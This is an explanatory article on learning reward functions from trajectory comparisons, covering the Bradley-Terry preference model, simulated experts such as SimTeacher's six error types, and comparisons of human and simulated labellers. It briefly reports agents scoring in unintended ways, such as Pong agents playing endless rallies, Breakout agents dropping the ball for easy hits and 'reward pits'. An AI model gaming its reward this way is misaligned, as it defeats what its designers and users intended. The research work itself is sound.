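# Learning reward functions from trajectory comparisons when the expert is simulated and makes mistakes

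## How a reward function is learned from comparisons, and why the expert is simulated

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent when nobody has written a formula for what it should do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the preference-based version, someone watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. An algorithm then looks for a reward function that explains those choices, and the agent trains on that function.

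Researchers learn reward functions from comparisons because good ones are hard to write by hand for tasks like scrambling an egg or driving a car, and because agents tend to score highly in ways the designer never intended. People also find comparisons easier to give than numerical scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

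The expert (also called the teacher, oracle, annotator or labeller) is the person or program that answers the comparisons. In most published experiments, the expert is simulated by a program that answers using a reward function the researchers already have.

### The walker

A common test case is the walker, a two-legged figure in a physics simulator that can move only within a vertical plane. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes it as part of a collection of control tasks. The walker's state at each moment consists of 18 numbers that describe the positions and velocities of its parts. The agent receives 24 readings of that state and responds with an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The policy is the rule that turns readings into actions, and training adjusts it.

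In the walking task, the reward at each step is a number between 0 and 1, built from terms for an upright torso, torso height and forward speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its return, the sum of its rewards, lies between 0 and 1,000. The task's designers wrote this ground-truth reward, and the learner never receives it in a preference experiment.

A segment is a short sequence of states and actions. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used 50-step walker segments in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, so each segment's return is between 0 and 50. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds.

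### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran the parts of the loop side by side. Later systems mostly take them in turn:

1. The agent acts, and the system stores what happens. An untrained walker only flails, which gives an expert little to choose between. PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms that Lee and colleagues benchmarked, therefore spends its first 10,000 steps on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips at least differ from one another.
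2. The system chooses pairs of segments from the store. A usual method is to keep three reward networks, draw many more candidate pairs than the expert will see, and keep the pairs on which the three networks disagree most about the likely answer.
3. The expert answers: the first segment, the second, or a tie. A human expert may also decline to compare the two, and the system then drops the pair.
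4. The system refits the reward networks to the answers collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the learned reward. PEBBLE also goes back through the stored experience and replaces the old reward numbers with new ones, since the reward function has just changed under the agent's feet.

The loop then returns to choosing pairs. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared human and simulated answers on the walker. They used 100 pairs every 20,000 steps for ten rounds, or 1,000 answers in total. The last round came at step 190,000 of 500,000, so the reward function stayed fixed for well over half of the agent's training.

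Christiano and colleagues got bad results when they collected all the answers at the start, although doing so is simpler. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Early answers cover only the clumsy behaviour of an early policy, so once the policy changes, the learned reward is applied to situations that no answer covers.

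### From answers to a reward

The refitting step needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that the expert prefers one segment to another. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a positive strength that nobody observes directly. An item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. Write each strength as $e$ raised to a score, let the score be the segment's return under the learned reward, and the result for segments A and B is

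$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

where $\hat R(A)$ is the sum of the learned rewards over the steps of A. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, in which the gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds of a win. Equal returns give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%.

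The probability that the expert prefers one segment to another depends only on the difference between their total rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change this probability when the segments are equally long, so no number of comparisons between such segments can determine the zero point of the reward scale. For that reason, Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned reward to an average of zero before training on it.

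The learner then chooses the reward function that makes the expert's actual answers as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

over all the pairs answered so far. If the expert chose A, then $y_A = 1$ and $y_B = 0$. A tie puts one half on each. For a plain choice only one term survives, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that came. An expected answer costs almost nothing and a surprising one costs a lot.

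Suppose the learned reward adds up to 20 over segment A and 22 over segment B, and the expert picks A. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.12, so the loss is 2.13. Calculus gives the direction of the correction: the loss falls if A's return rises or B's return drops, in each case at a rate of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. With a step size of one half, A moves up to 20.44 and B down to 21.56. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.12, the probability of the expert's answer rises to 0.25, and the loss falls to 1.40. The model still has the pair in the wrong order, but less badly. (A real system adjusts the weights of a network, not the two returns themselves, so the returns of similar segments shift as well.)

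If the model had started with A at 22 and B at 20, the same answer would have produced a push of only 0.12, about seven times weaker. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes the same pattern in a related method, where the pairs that the model has in the wrong order contribute the largest corrections. This is sensible when the expert is right. But a mistaken answer about a pair that the model already orders correctly also contradicts the model's ordering, so it produces a large push in the wrong direction.

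The correction also gives each of the 50 steps in A the same upward push, because the answer doesn't show which step earned the preference. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), lists this as a general challenge for comparisons of whole stretches of behaviour, which are nonetheless the most common kind. The network has to learn which steps matter from many pairs. If upright postures appear in winning segments more often than in losing ones, their reward gradually rises.

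### Why researchers replace the person with a program

The simplest simulated expert adds up the ground-truth reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. It takes a few lines of code and answers immediately.

A single training run with a person is not especially expensive. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds per comparison, and a whole experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. Using people becomes impractical when runs must be repeated. Reinforcement learning gives different results from different random starting points, so Lee and colleagues ran every setting ten times, for two algorithms on four tasks. Their budgets went up to 2,000 answers per run for locomotion and 20,000 for robot-arm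 tasks. At four seconds an answer, ten runs of one algorithm on one task at the largest budget would take more than 220 hours of a person's time.

Researchers also can't easily reuse the answers. The clips come from the agent's own behaviour, so changing the algorithm changes the questions, and someone has to answer the new ones during training. Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five runs for their simulated expert but reported a single run for each task with people. One of those runs progressed irregularly because a contractor strayed from the usual schedule. Metcalf and colleagues had 50 people judge every pair, which took 2,033 participants with an average of 138 answers each, or roughly 280,000 answers for three walker tasks. They wanted to measure how far people agree, so a human experiment can use fewer answers, but few groups will collect this many each time they adjust an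 algorithm.

Cost might come down. The other reason for simulating would remain, which is that nobody can look up a person's own reward function. As Lee and colleagues point out, an experiment with a human expert therefore has no ground truth against which to score the result. With a simulated expert the researchers know exactly which reward produced the answers, and they can measure how much of it the trained agent collects. The usual measure is the normalised return:

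$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the policy trained on the learned reward}}{\text{average return of a policy trained directly on the ground-truth reward}}$$

The ground-truth reward scores both policies. If direct training gets the walker to 950 and training from comparisons gets it to 760, the normalised return is 0.8. The value can exceed 1, because the denominator is the return one particular algorithm achieved, not the best achievable return. Lee and colleagues take the ratio at the end of training, while Metcalf and colleagues average it over all of training, so their figures are not interchangeable. Averaging gives a slow learner a lower score even if it reaches the same final return.

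The practice is as common now as it was in 2017. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used a scripted expert for their main experiments, which covered eight tasks with ten runs each, and described large amounts of human feedback as too expensive for training real robots. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) takes its simulated answers from the environment's reward on six control tasks and scores the agents by that same reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only simulated answers in its main experiments, though a supplementary test draws on crowd-sourced human ones. In this literature, "synthetic" can have a broader meaning. *PrefMoE* (2026), for example, also applies the word to answers from large language models, which lack the main advantage of a simulated expert because no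 known reward function lies behind them.

### The reward that nobody has

Simulating an expert requires the ground-truth reward, but learning from comparisons is meant for tasks that lack one. Christiano and colleagues expected their approach to be of practical use when there is no reward function to score against. They demonstrated it on a simulated one-legged robot, which learned to do backflips from 900 human answers in under an hour. To simulate an expert for that task, someone would have to write a reward function for backflips, and could then train the robot on it directly, without comparisons. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, make the same point about practical applications in general. They still want simulated experts at the core of any evaluation, because consistent answers that are easy to collect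 allow fair comparisons between methods. But they object that such experts never get tired, misunderstand the task or keep the algorithm waiting.

A result with a simulated expert carries over to people only if something like a step-by-step reward lies behind a person's preferences and the person answers from it in roughly the way the program does. Neither assumption can be taken for granted. In the 2017 experiments, for example, the standard rewards for the simulated robots included a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, which a viewer cannot see in a video clip. Christiano and colleagues concluded that these rewards represented human preferences poorly, so they removed the penalty from the ground-truth reward before running the comparison.

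Researchers hold broadly three views on how to model the expert. Metcalf and colleagues conclude, with reservations, that an error-free expert, which always prefers the segment with the higher return, is a good enough stand-in for people when developing and comparing methods. Lee and colleagues consider that expert unrealistic and build errors into the simulated expert, such as random slips and short-sightedness, to test which methods still work despite them. Others deny that people judge a segment by adding up its rewards, with or without noise, and would replace the sum, for instance with regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions from the same states.

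## How simulated experts are programmed to err

Lee and colleagues wrote a short program, SimTeacher, that can simulate every expert in their benchmark. It takes a pair of segments, looks up the ground-truth reward of each step, and returns an answer. Five settings determine how it answers: a skip threshold, a tie threshold, a rationality constant β, a discount factor γ and a random-mistake rate ε. It simulates the error-free expert when both thresholds and ε are zero, β is infinite and γ is 1.

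Three invented walker segments, each 50 steps long, show what the settings do:

- In segment A, the walker strides along well for 40 steps and earns 0.475 on each, then stumbles and earns 0.2 on each of the last ten. Its return is 19 + 2 = 21.
- In segment B, the walker keeps up a steady pace worth 0.4 per step. Its return is 20.
- In segment C, the walker is steady but slower, at 0.32 per step. Its return is 16.

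So A is better than B by 1 point and better than C by 5. Suppose also that the current policy earns 400 points in an average episode of 1,000 steps.

### SimTeacher, line by line

SimTeacher begins by checking whether the pair is worth answering. It discards the pair if even the better segment has a return below the skip threshold:

$$\max\big(R(A), R(B)\big) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$$

The simulated expert skips a pair when neither clip shows any of the desired behaviour, on the assumption that a person would rather not compare them. One decent clip is enough for the expert to keep the pair.

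A fixed threshold would be hard to carry from task to task, because every task has its own scale of reward. Lee and colleagues therefore tie the threshold to how well the agent is doing at the time:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $H$ is the length of a segment, $T$ the length of an episode, and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the current policy's average return. The expert skips a pair only if both segments earn less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a segment. The walker's policy earns 400 points in 1,000 steps, or an average of 20 per 50-step segment, so the threshold is 2, and all three example segments are far above it. The threshold rises as the agent improves, from 0.2 when the average return is 40 to 4.5 when it is 900, so the expert compares two segments worth 3 points each early in training but skips them later.

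(The formula only makes sense for rewards that are mostly positive. If a task's reward consisted entirely of penalties, the average return and the threshold would be negative. The expert would then skip nearly every pair, since a typical segment would fall below a tenth of a negative average.)

If the pair survives, SimTeacher checks for a tie. It calls the segments equal if

$$|R(A) - R(B)| < \delta_{\text{equal}}$$

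with the same moving threshold, which is 2 in the example. A and B are 1 point apart, so the expert calls them equal. A and C are 5 apart, so it goes on to choose between them.

Other researchers treat close pairs differently. The simulated expert of Christiano and colleagues called a tie only when the two returns were exactly equal, which happened fairly often in Atari games because two short clips may both score nothing. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had trouble with near-ties in the driving game Enduro. Points there accumulate with the car's speed, so two almost identical clips can differ by a single point, and their simulated expert still chose between them. The learned reward failed to reproduce many of these choices, but it did pick up the important events, such as crashes, and the agent played well. Metz,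 Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, dropped any pair whose returns differed by less than 10% of the standard deviation of returns.

For the remaining pairs, SimTeacher draws an answer at random from a softmax formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[D(A) - D(B)]}}, \qquad D(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t(A)$$

where $r_t(A)$ is the ground-truth reward at step $t$ of segment A. With γ = 1 the weighted sum $D$ is simply the return. At β = 1, the expert then gets A and B the wrong way round with probability $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27%, and A and C with probability $1/(1+e^{5})$, or 0.7%. At β = 0 it tosses a coin for every pair, and as β grows its errors disappear.

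This is the learner's preference model with two extra settings, β and γ. When both equal 1, the two formulas are identical, so the learner's assumption about how the expert answers is exactly right. This assumption is wrong for the error-free expert, which judges even the closest pairs correctly.

The discount factor γ makes the expert short-sighted, in the sense that it mostly judges a clip by how the clip ends. The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on back to the start. With γ = 0.9, the first of 50 steps has a weight of only 0.006. The weights of all 50 steps add up to 9.95 and those of the last ten to 6.51, so the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total. (Reinforcement learning algorithms have a discount factor of their own, also called γ and set to 0.99 in B-Pref. It works in the other direction and gives less weight to rewards that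 come later.)

Segment A ends with a stumble, so it does badly under these weights:

$$D(A) = 0.475 \times 3.44 + 0.2 \times 6.51 = 2.93$$

B comes to 0.4 × 9.95 = 3.98 and C to 0.32 × 9.95 = 3.18. A short-sighted expert with infinite β always prefers both to A, even though A has the highest return. It ranks B and C correctly, because both are steady and the weights shrink both returns by the same factor. Short-sightedness matters only when the quality of the behaviour changes during a clip.

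In the last operation, the flip, SimTeacher reverses its choice of segment with probability ε, whatever the segments contain. Lee and colleagues intend this to model accidental errors. The flip applies only to plain choices, so SimTeacher never turns a tie into a preference or skips a pair by accident. If a quarter of an expert's answers are ties, ε = 0.1 reverses 7.5% of all its answers.

### The six standard experts

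In their experiments, Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so that they could attribute any loss of performance to a single kind of error. That gives six experts, which answer the two example pairs as follows:

| Expert | What changes | A (21) against B (20) | A (21) against C (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | nothing | A | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A, but B 27% of the time | A, but C 0.7% of the time |
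| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A, but B 10% of the time | A, but C 10% of the time |
| Skip | moving skip threshold, here 2 | A | A |
| Equal | moving tie threshold, here 2 | tie | A |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | always B | always C |

(Anyone who rebuilds these from the paper should take the settings from its main text. The list in the appendix gives the Mistake expert ε = 0, which would make it a second Oracle.)

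Only Stoc, Mistake and Myopic ever prefer the worse segment. Skip withholds some answers and Equal declines to choose between closely matched segments, and Lee and colleagues group both with the Oracle as experts that give correct labels. The algorithms they tested often did poorly under Stoc and Mistake.

Lee and colleagues don't claim that any one of the six matches a real person, and they point out that the settings can be combined. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1 together, the chance of a wrong answer is

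$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the softmax step goes wrong. This comes to 32% for A against B and 10.5% for A against C. The total for the close pair is less than 27% plus 10%, because a flip sometimes puts a wrong choice right.

Combining β with γ is more likely to mislead. An expert with β = 1 and no discounting misranks B and C 1.8% of the time, since their returns are 4 points apart. Setting γ to 0.9 shrinks the gap to 0.8 and raises the error rate to 31%. The choice becomes much noisier because discounting makes all the returns about five times smaller while β stays the same. Short-sightedness in the ordinary sense isn't the cause, since neither segment changes pace. Someone who ran this expert and saw the agent fail might blame short-sightedness when the cause was random error.

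### Which pairs the errors fall on

One formula covers all the experts that make wrong choices. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the probability of an answer as

$$P_{\text{noisy}}(A \succ B) = P_{\text{true}}(A \succ B)\,\big(1 - N(A,B)\big) + P_{\text{true}}(B \succ A)\,N(A,B)$$

where $P_{\text{true}}$ describes the error-free expert and $N(A,B)$ is the chance of a reversal for that particular pair. For the Mistake expert, $N$ is the constant 0.1. For Stoc it is $1/(1+e^{\beta|R(A)-R(B)|})$, which falls from one half for equal returns towards zero for very unequal ones. For Myopic it is either 0 or 1, depending on how the two clips end. The study itself concentrates on cases where $N$ depends on features of the segments, which a single constant can't represent.

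Two experts with the same overall error rate can therefore make very different mistakes. Nearly all of Stoc's errors are on pairs where the choice hardly matters, whereas the Mistake expert is as likely to prefer a fallen walker to a striding one as it is to misrank two similar strides. A person could plausibly make both kinds of error, by misjudging close pairs and by occasionally pressing the wrong button, but neither expert simulates both.

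Metz and colleagues instead add random noise to the underlying rewards and have an otherwise error-free expert compare segments using the noisy rewards. They note that this mostly affects segments with similar rewards. If the noise on each return follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expert gets A and B wrong 24% of the time and A and C about 0.02% of the time, so it behaves much like Stoc. If the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values) with scale 1/β, the procedure gives exactly the softmax formula.

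### Why β = 1 is a different expert in every task

The softmax formula contains β only as a multiplier of the difference in returns, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A value of β therefore has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward. That scale is largely arbitrary, since multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is best.

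Even when the task, the segments and β stay the same, the expert's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. If the walker's designers had scored each step from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, A would lead B by 100 points, and an expert with β = 1 would practically never make a mistake. If they had scored each step from 0 to 0.1, the same expert would get A and B wrong 48% of the time and A and C wrong 38% of the time, which is not much better than guessing at random.

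Segment length has a similar effect. B earns 0.08 more than C at every step, so the gap is 4 over 50 steps, with an error rate of 1.8%, and 2 over 25 steps, with an error rate of 12%. Lee and colleagues used 50-step segments for the two walking tasks and 25-step segments for the two robot-arm tasks, with β = 1 throughout. They made the skip and tie thresholds adaptive because reward scales differ, but they did not adjust β in the same way. So when Stoc harms learning more on one task than on another, part of the difference may be that it made more mistakes on that task.

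The effect of γ = 0.9 also depends on segment length, though not on reward scale. The last fifth of a segment carries 65% of the weight in a 50-step segment and 44% in a 25-step one. Only ε means the same thing in every task (ties aside), so the Mistake expert is the easiest to compare across tasks.

Averaging rewards over a segment instead of adding them would remove the effect of length. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this on the learner's side, in a system where users mark single segments as good or bad. But the reward scale still matters, and an expert that compared averages would need a much larger β. A's lead over C is 5 points in total but only 0.1 per step, so at β = 1 such an expert would get the pair wrong 48% of the time.

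Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, deal with the scale directly. They needed simulated answers for three tasks with wildly different rewards. In their insulin task the death of the patient costs 10 trillion points, while in their pandemic task changing the lockdown rules by one stage costs 0.02. They multiply the reward by a constant $c$, chosen so that the average probability of preferring the better of two trajectories is 0.9:

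$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,|\Delta_i|}} = 0.9$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in return for pair $i$ and the sum runs over the pairs in a fixed set of trajectories. (The comparisons in this study are between imagined trajectories, which consist only of totals for a handful of features. The constant therefore multiplies a stand-in for the ground-truth reward, one that can score such totals.)

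The three walker segments form three pairs, with gaps of 1, 4 and 5. Their average probability at $c = 1$ is 0.902, so the right constant is about 0.98, which hardly changes the expert. If the designers had scored the walker from 0 to 100, the constant would be 0.0098 and the expert would be the same, which is the purpose of adjusting the constant.

This makes "10% errors on average" mean the same thing in each task, but only for the pairs used to compute the average. A learner usually queries other pairs. When Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing queries for a four-legged robot, the methods that select uncertain pairs got more ties from the Equal expert than other methods did. This suggests that these methods select pairs with similar returns, which are the pairs on which a softmax expert errs most. The error rate among the answers the learner receives can therefore be well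 above 10%. It can also drift during a run, since the segments change as the policy does.

A simpler precaution is to count the errors afterwards and publish the number. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this for a set of 300,000 softmax answers, 33.6% of which differ from an error-free expert's. An expert with β = 1 would have the same error rate if every pair were 0.68 points apart. Readers can compare the 33.6% with the Mistake expert's 10% without knowing the rewards in either study.

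### Flips, random answers and a misread 10%

A person who presses a button without looking will be right half the time. An expert that answers at random in 10% of cases therefore makes 5% errors, not 10%. Let $P$ be the probability that an expert prefers A before any such lapses. If the expert flips its answer with probability ε, the probability becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

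If it answers at random with probability ρ instead, the probability becomes

$$(1-\rho)P + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

Answering at random with probability ρ is equivalent to flipping the correct answer with probability ε when ρ = 2ε. A 10% chance of a random answer is therefore equivalent to a 5% flip rate, and the Mistake expert's 10% flip rate is equivalent to a 20% chance of a random answer. An expert that always answers at random provides no information, but one that always flips is as informative as an error-free expert once the learner knows to reverse its answers.

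In the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, the simulated expert made no errors, but the learner's preference model assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random. This amounts to a 5% error rate, because a random choice between two clips is wrong half the time. Christiano and colleagues added the assumption because people have some constant chance of making an error even when one clip is obviously better, whereas the plain softmax formula implies that this chance shrinks to nothing. The 10% figure is easy to misread as the expert's error rate. Metz and colleagues, for example, describe the paper as assuming a 10% rate of mislabelling, "implemented via preference label switching", but Christiano and colleagues switched no labels.

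Ibarz and colleagues write the same assumption as a formula. In place of the softmax probability $\hat P$, the learner uses

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

which never falls below 0.05 or rises above 0.95. In most of their experiments the expert was an error-free program, so the learner was allowing for mistakes that never came.

When mistakes do come, the assumption limits the harm. Suppose the learned reward already puts A ahead of C by 5, and the expert answers C by mistake. Under the plain softmax model this answer has a probability of 0.0067. The loss is 5.0, and the correction pushes the two returns towards each other at a rate of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. With the 10% assumption the probability is 0.056, nearly all of which comes from the chance of a random answer. The loss drops to 2.9 and the push to 0.11. For A against B, where the learned gap is only 1 and a mistaken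 answer is less surprising, the push barely changes, from 0.73 to 0.61. The learner largely discounts answers that contradict a large gap and still takes notice of those that contradict a small one. (This relies on the learned reward being roughly right already. If it is badly wrong, the learner will discount correct answers in the same way.)

Ibarz and colleagues also ran experiments in which the simulated expert mislabeled pairs at several different rates. They had observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their human answers and wanted to know how much of the gap between human and simulated experts such mistakes could explain. Lee and colleagues give no empirical basis for the Mistake expert's ε = 0.1. The human rates offer some support for it, but they come from Atari games and may not hold elsewhere. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested *RIME*, a method for learning from unreliable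 answers, using a simulated expert with flip rates of up to 0.3. When they asked five students without robotics training to judge a one-legged robot's backflips, nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task.

Lee and colleagues cite both earlier papers for the 10% assumption, but they apply the formula to the expert's answer instead of the learner's prediction, so that a plain choice of C counts as 95% for C and 5% for A. Machine-learning researchers call this label smoothing, and its effect is quite different. When the learned reward puts A ahead by 5 and the expert mistakenly answers C, the push is 0.95 − 0.0067 = 0.94, only slightly less than the 0.99 of the plain model. Label smoothing instead stops the learner from becoming too confident. Even if the expert always prefers A to C, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.95,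 or a learned gap of about 2.9, and rises beyond that.

Lee and colleagues found that label smoothing helped only slightly against the Mistake expert, and Cheng and colleagues, who used the same formula with 30% flips, found that it hardly helped. We would expect both results from the arithmetic, and they don't count against the assumption that Christiano and colleagues actually made.

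## The case for testing with an error-free simulated expert

Anyone who simulates a fallible expert has to pick values for β, γ and ε, and nobody knows which values describe people. An error-free expert needs no such choices, so two research groups that show it the same pair of trajectories get the same answer.

The main argument for using one is that it makes failures easier to diagnose. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four reasons why an agent trained from comparisons might play badly:

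1. The reward network fails to fit the expert's answers.
2. The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
3. The expert picks the wrong segment by mistake.
4. The expert wants something other than what the ground-truth reward pays for.

With a human expert, all four can occur at once, and a poor final score doesn't show which one caused it. An error-free expert rules out mistaken answers and differing aims. Any remaining problem comes from the method, so the researchers know where to look.

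Since simulated answers require no human time, researchers can also repeat runs and change one thing at a time. To find out which parts of their algorithm mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time, trained each version on 700 simulated answers, and averaged five runs on the robot tasks. Choosing the pairs on which the reward networks disagreed hurt performance on some tasks. In another version, the expert gave the exact total reward of each segment instead of a comparison. The robots learned much less well from these totals, even though they seem more informative, probably because they vary so much in scale. That test required a simulated expert, because people can't give exact totals.

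Ibarz and colleagues compared three training setups on nine Atari games, using four different numbers of answers for each setup. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 324 runs and a little over a million answers.

Direct comparisons between people and programs mostly support treating error-free answers as the best that any method could hope for, though there are exceptions. If a method fails with error-free answers, a trial with people would therefore probably be a waste of time.

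### People against the program in 2017

For each of eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained one agent on 700 human answers and compared it with agents trained on 350, 700 and 1,400 error-free simulated answers. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched direct training on the ground-truth reward, and with 1,400 simulated answers it did slightly better. The researchers guess that the learned reward function also assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward a little later, which gives the agent earlier guidance.

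Depending on the task, 700 human answers trained an agent about as well as 350 to 700 simulated ones. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, agents trained on human answers did significantly better than those trained on simulated ones. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which proved a useful intermediate goal. The ground-truth reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped less.

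In the Atari experiments, people gave 5,500 answers for each of seven games. On most games, agents trained on these answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons: labelling errors, disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace, which can concentrate the answers on a narrow part of the agent's behaviour. Although uneven pace has nothing to do with anyone's judgement, a simulated expert that answers instantly removes it along with the errors.

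In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Human feedback worked better in the driving game Enduro. An agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely discovers what earns points, and neither the ground-truth reward nor the simulated expert helped much. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and their agent beat the one that the same algorithm trained on the real score. By the simulated expert's standard, it is an error to prefer a clip in which the agent nearly passes another car to a clip that also scores nothing, but in Enduro such errors helped the agent learn to play.

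These comparisons are only rough. Each human curve is a single run and could be above or below the simulated average by luck, so "half as efficient" is an estimate without an error bar. An author, rather than a contractor, gave the answers for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah.

The researchers also made the human and simulated experts more alike before comparing them. They dropped the torque penalty from the ground-truth reward and told the contractors what to prefer. For the walker, contractors were told to prioritize movement to the right and use height to break ties. Atari contractors had to play the game for five minutes before they started. The human runs therefore measure how well people follow written instructions, an easier task than expressing a preference that nobody has put into words.

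Even so, the instructions didn't always match the reward. In Reacher, where a robot arm should stay close to a target, contractors were told that a clip with the arm near for a while and far for a while was worse than one with the arm at an intermediate distance throughout. Without the torque penalty, the reward is a linear function of distance alone. An error-free simulated expert therefore rates the two clips equally if their average distance is the same, while a contractor who followed the instructions perfectly would have preferred the second.

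### Why human answers did worse in Ibarz's games

Ibarz and colleagues first trained their agents on recordings of an expert game tester, then on up to 6,800 comparisons. Human and simulated answers led to similar results in most games. Human answers led to better results only in Beamrider, a shooting game, and to clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

To find out why, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the game score for stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the learned reward matches the score apart from its scale and zero point, the points fall on a straight line. With simulated answers, the points fell reasonably close to a line in most games, so the reward network was able to fit correct answers. With human answers, the points strayed from a line in the same three games where the agents had done worse.

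Part of the trouble was that people wanted other things than points. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration with many ways to die, they marked down clips in which the character died. The game itself takes no points away for this, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent learned that it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. (A clip lasts 1.7 seconds, so many clips probably showed a hit and no point, which would make this an easy habit to fall into.)

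The contractors also tried to guide the agent by preferring clips in which it seemed to explore in particular directions. Guidance had helped in Enduro, but in games where points are rare it led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent gets stuck in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. For example, if the learned reward is high whenever the agent heads towards a ladder, the agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the ladder and turning back, without ever climbing it.

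That leaves plain mistakes, which Ibarz and colleagues observed at rates of 5% to 10% in their human experiments. In their mislabelling experiment, which otherwise used the same training setup as the human runs, such rates made little difference in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where they badly hurt performance, so mistakes explain part of the poor human result there. Most of the gap in Pong and Breakout therefore has another cause, and differing aims are the obvious candidate.

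This illustrates the diagnostic argument, because without simulated answers the researchers couldn't have distinguished a bad reward network from a contractor's dislike of watching the character die. However, their list of causes omits the delay in human answers. The simulated expert answered after every round of training, while people answered about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. The reward network in the human runs was therefore often out of date, which may explain some of the gap. As in 2017, there was only one human run to compare with the simulated ones.

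### What counts as a mistake?

The figure of 5% to 10% is hard to interpret because Ibarz and colleagues never define a mistake. Mistakes can be counted in at least three ways, each of which measures something different.

The simplest way to measure mistakes is to count every answer that disagrees with the game score, but this mixes slips with differing aims, which the mislabelling experiment was meant to separate. A contractor who always marks down deaths would make a "mistake" each time the score ignores a death, however carefully they watched the clips. Counting this way would also make the experiment a poor imitation of people, because random flips tend to cancel out over many pairs, while a consistent dislike of dying doesn't.

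Another way is to show people the same pair twice and count how often they change their minds. This leaves their aims out of it, but the resulting number is not an error rate. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other, two answers to the same pair disagree with probability

$$2e(1-e)$$

so a 10% rate of changed answers corresponds to an error rate of only 5.3%, and 5% corresponds to 2.6%. Finally, a researcher could review the answers and count those that look like obvious slips, which would probably give the lowest rate of all.

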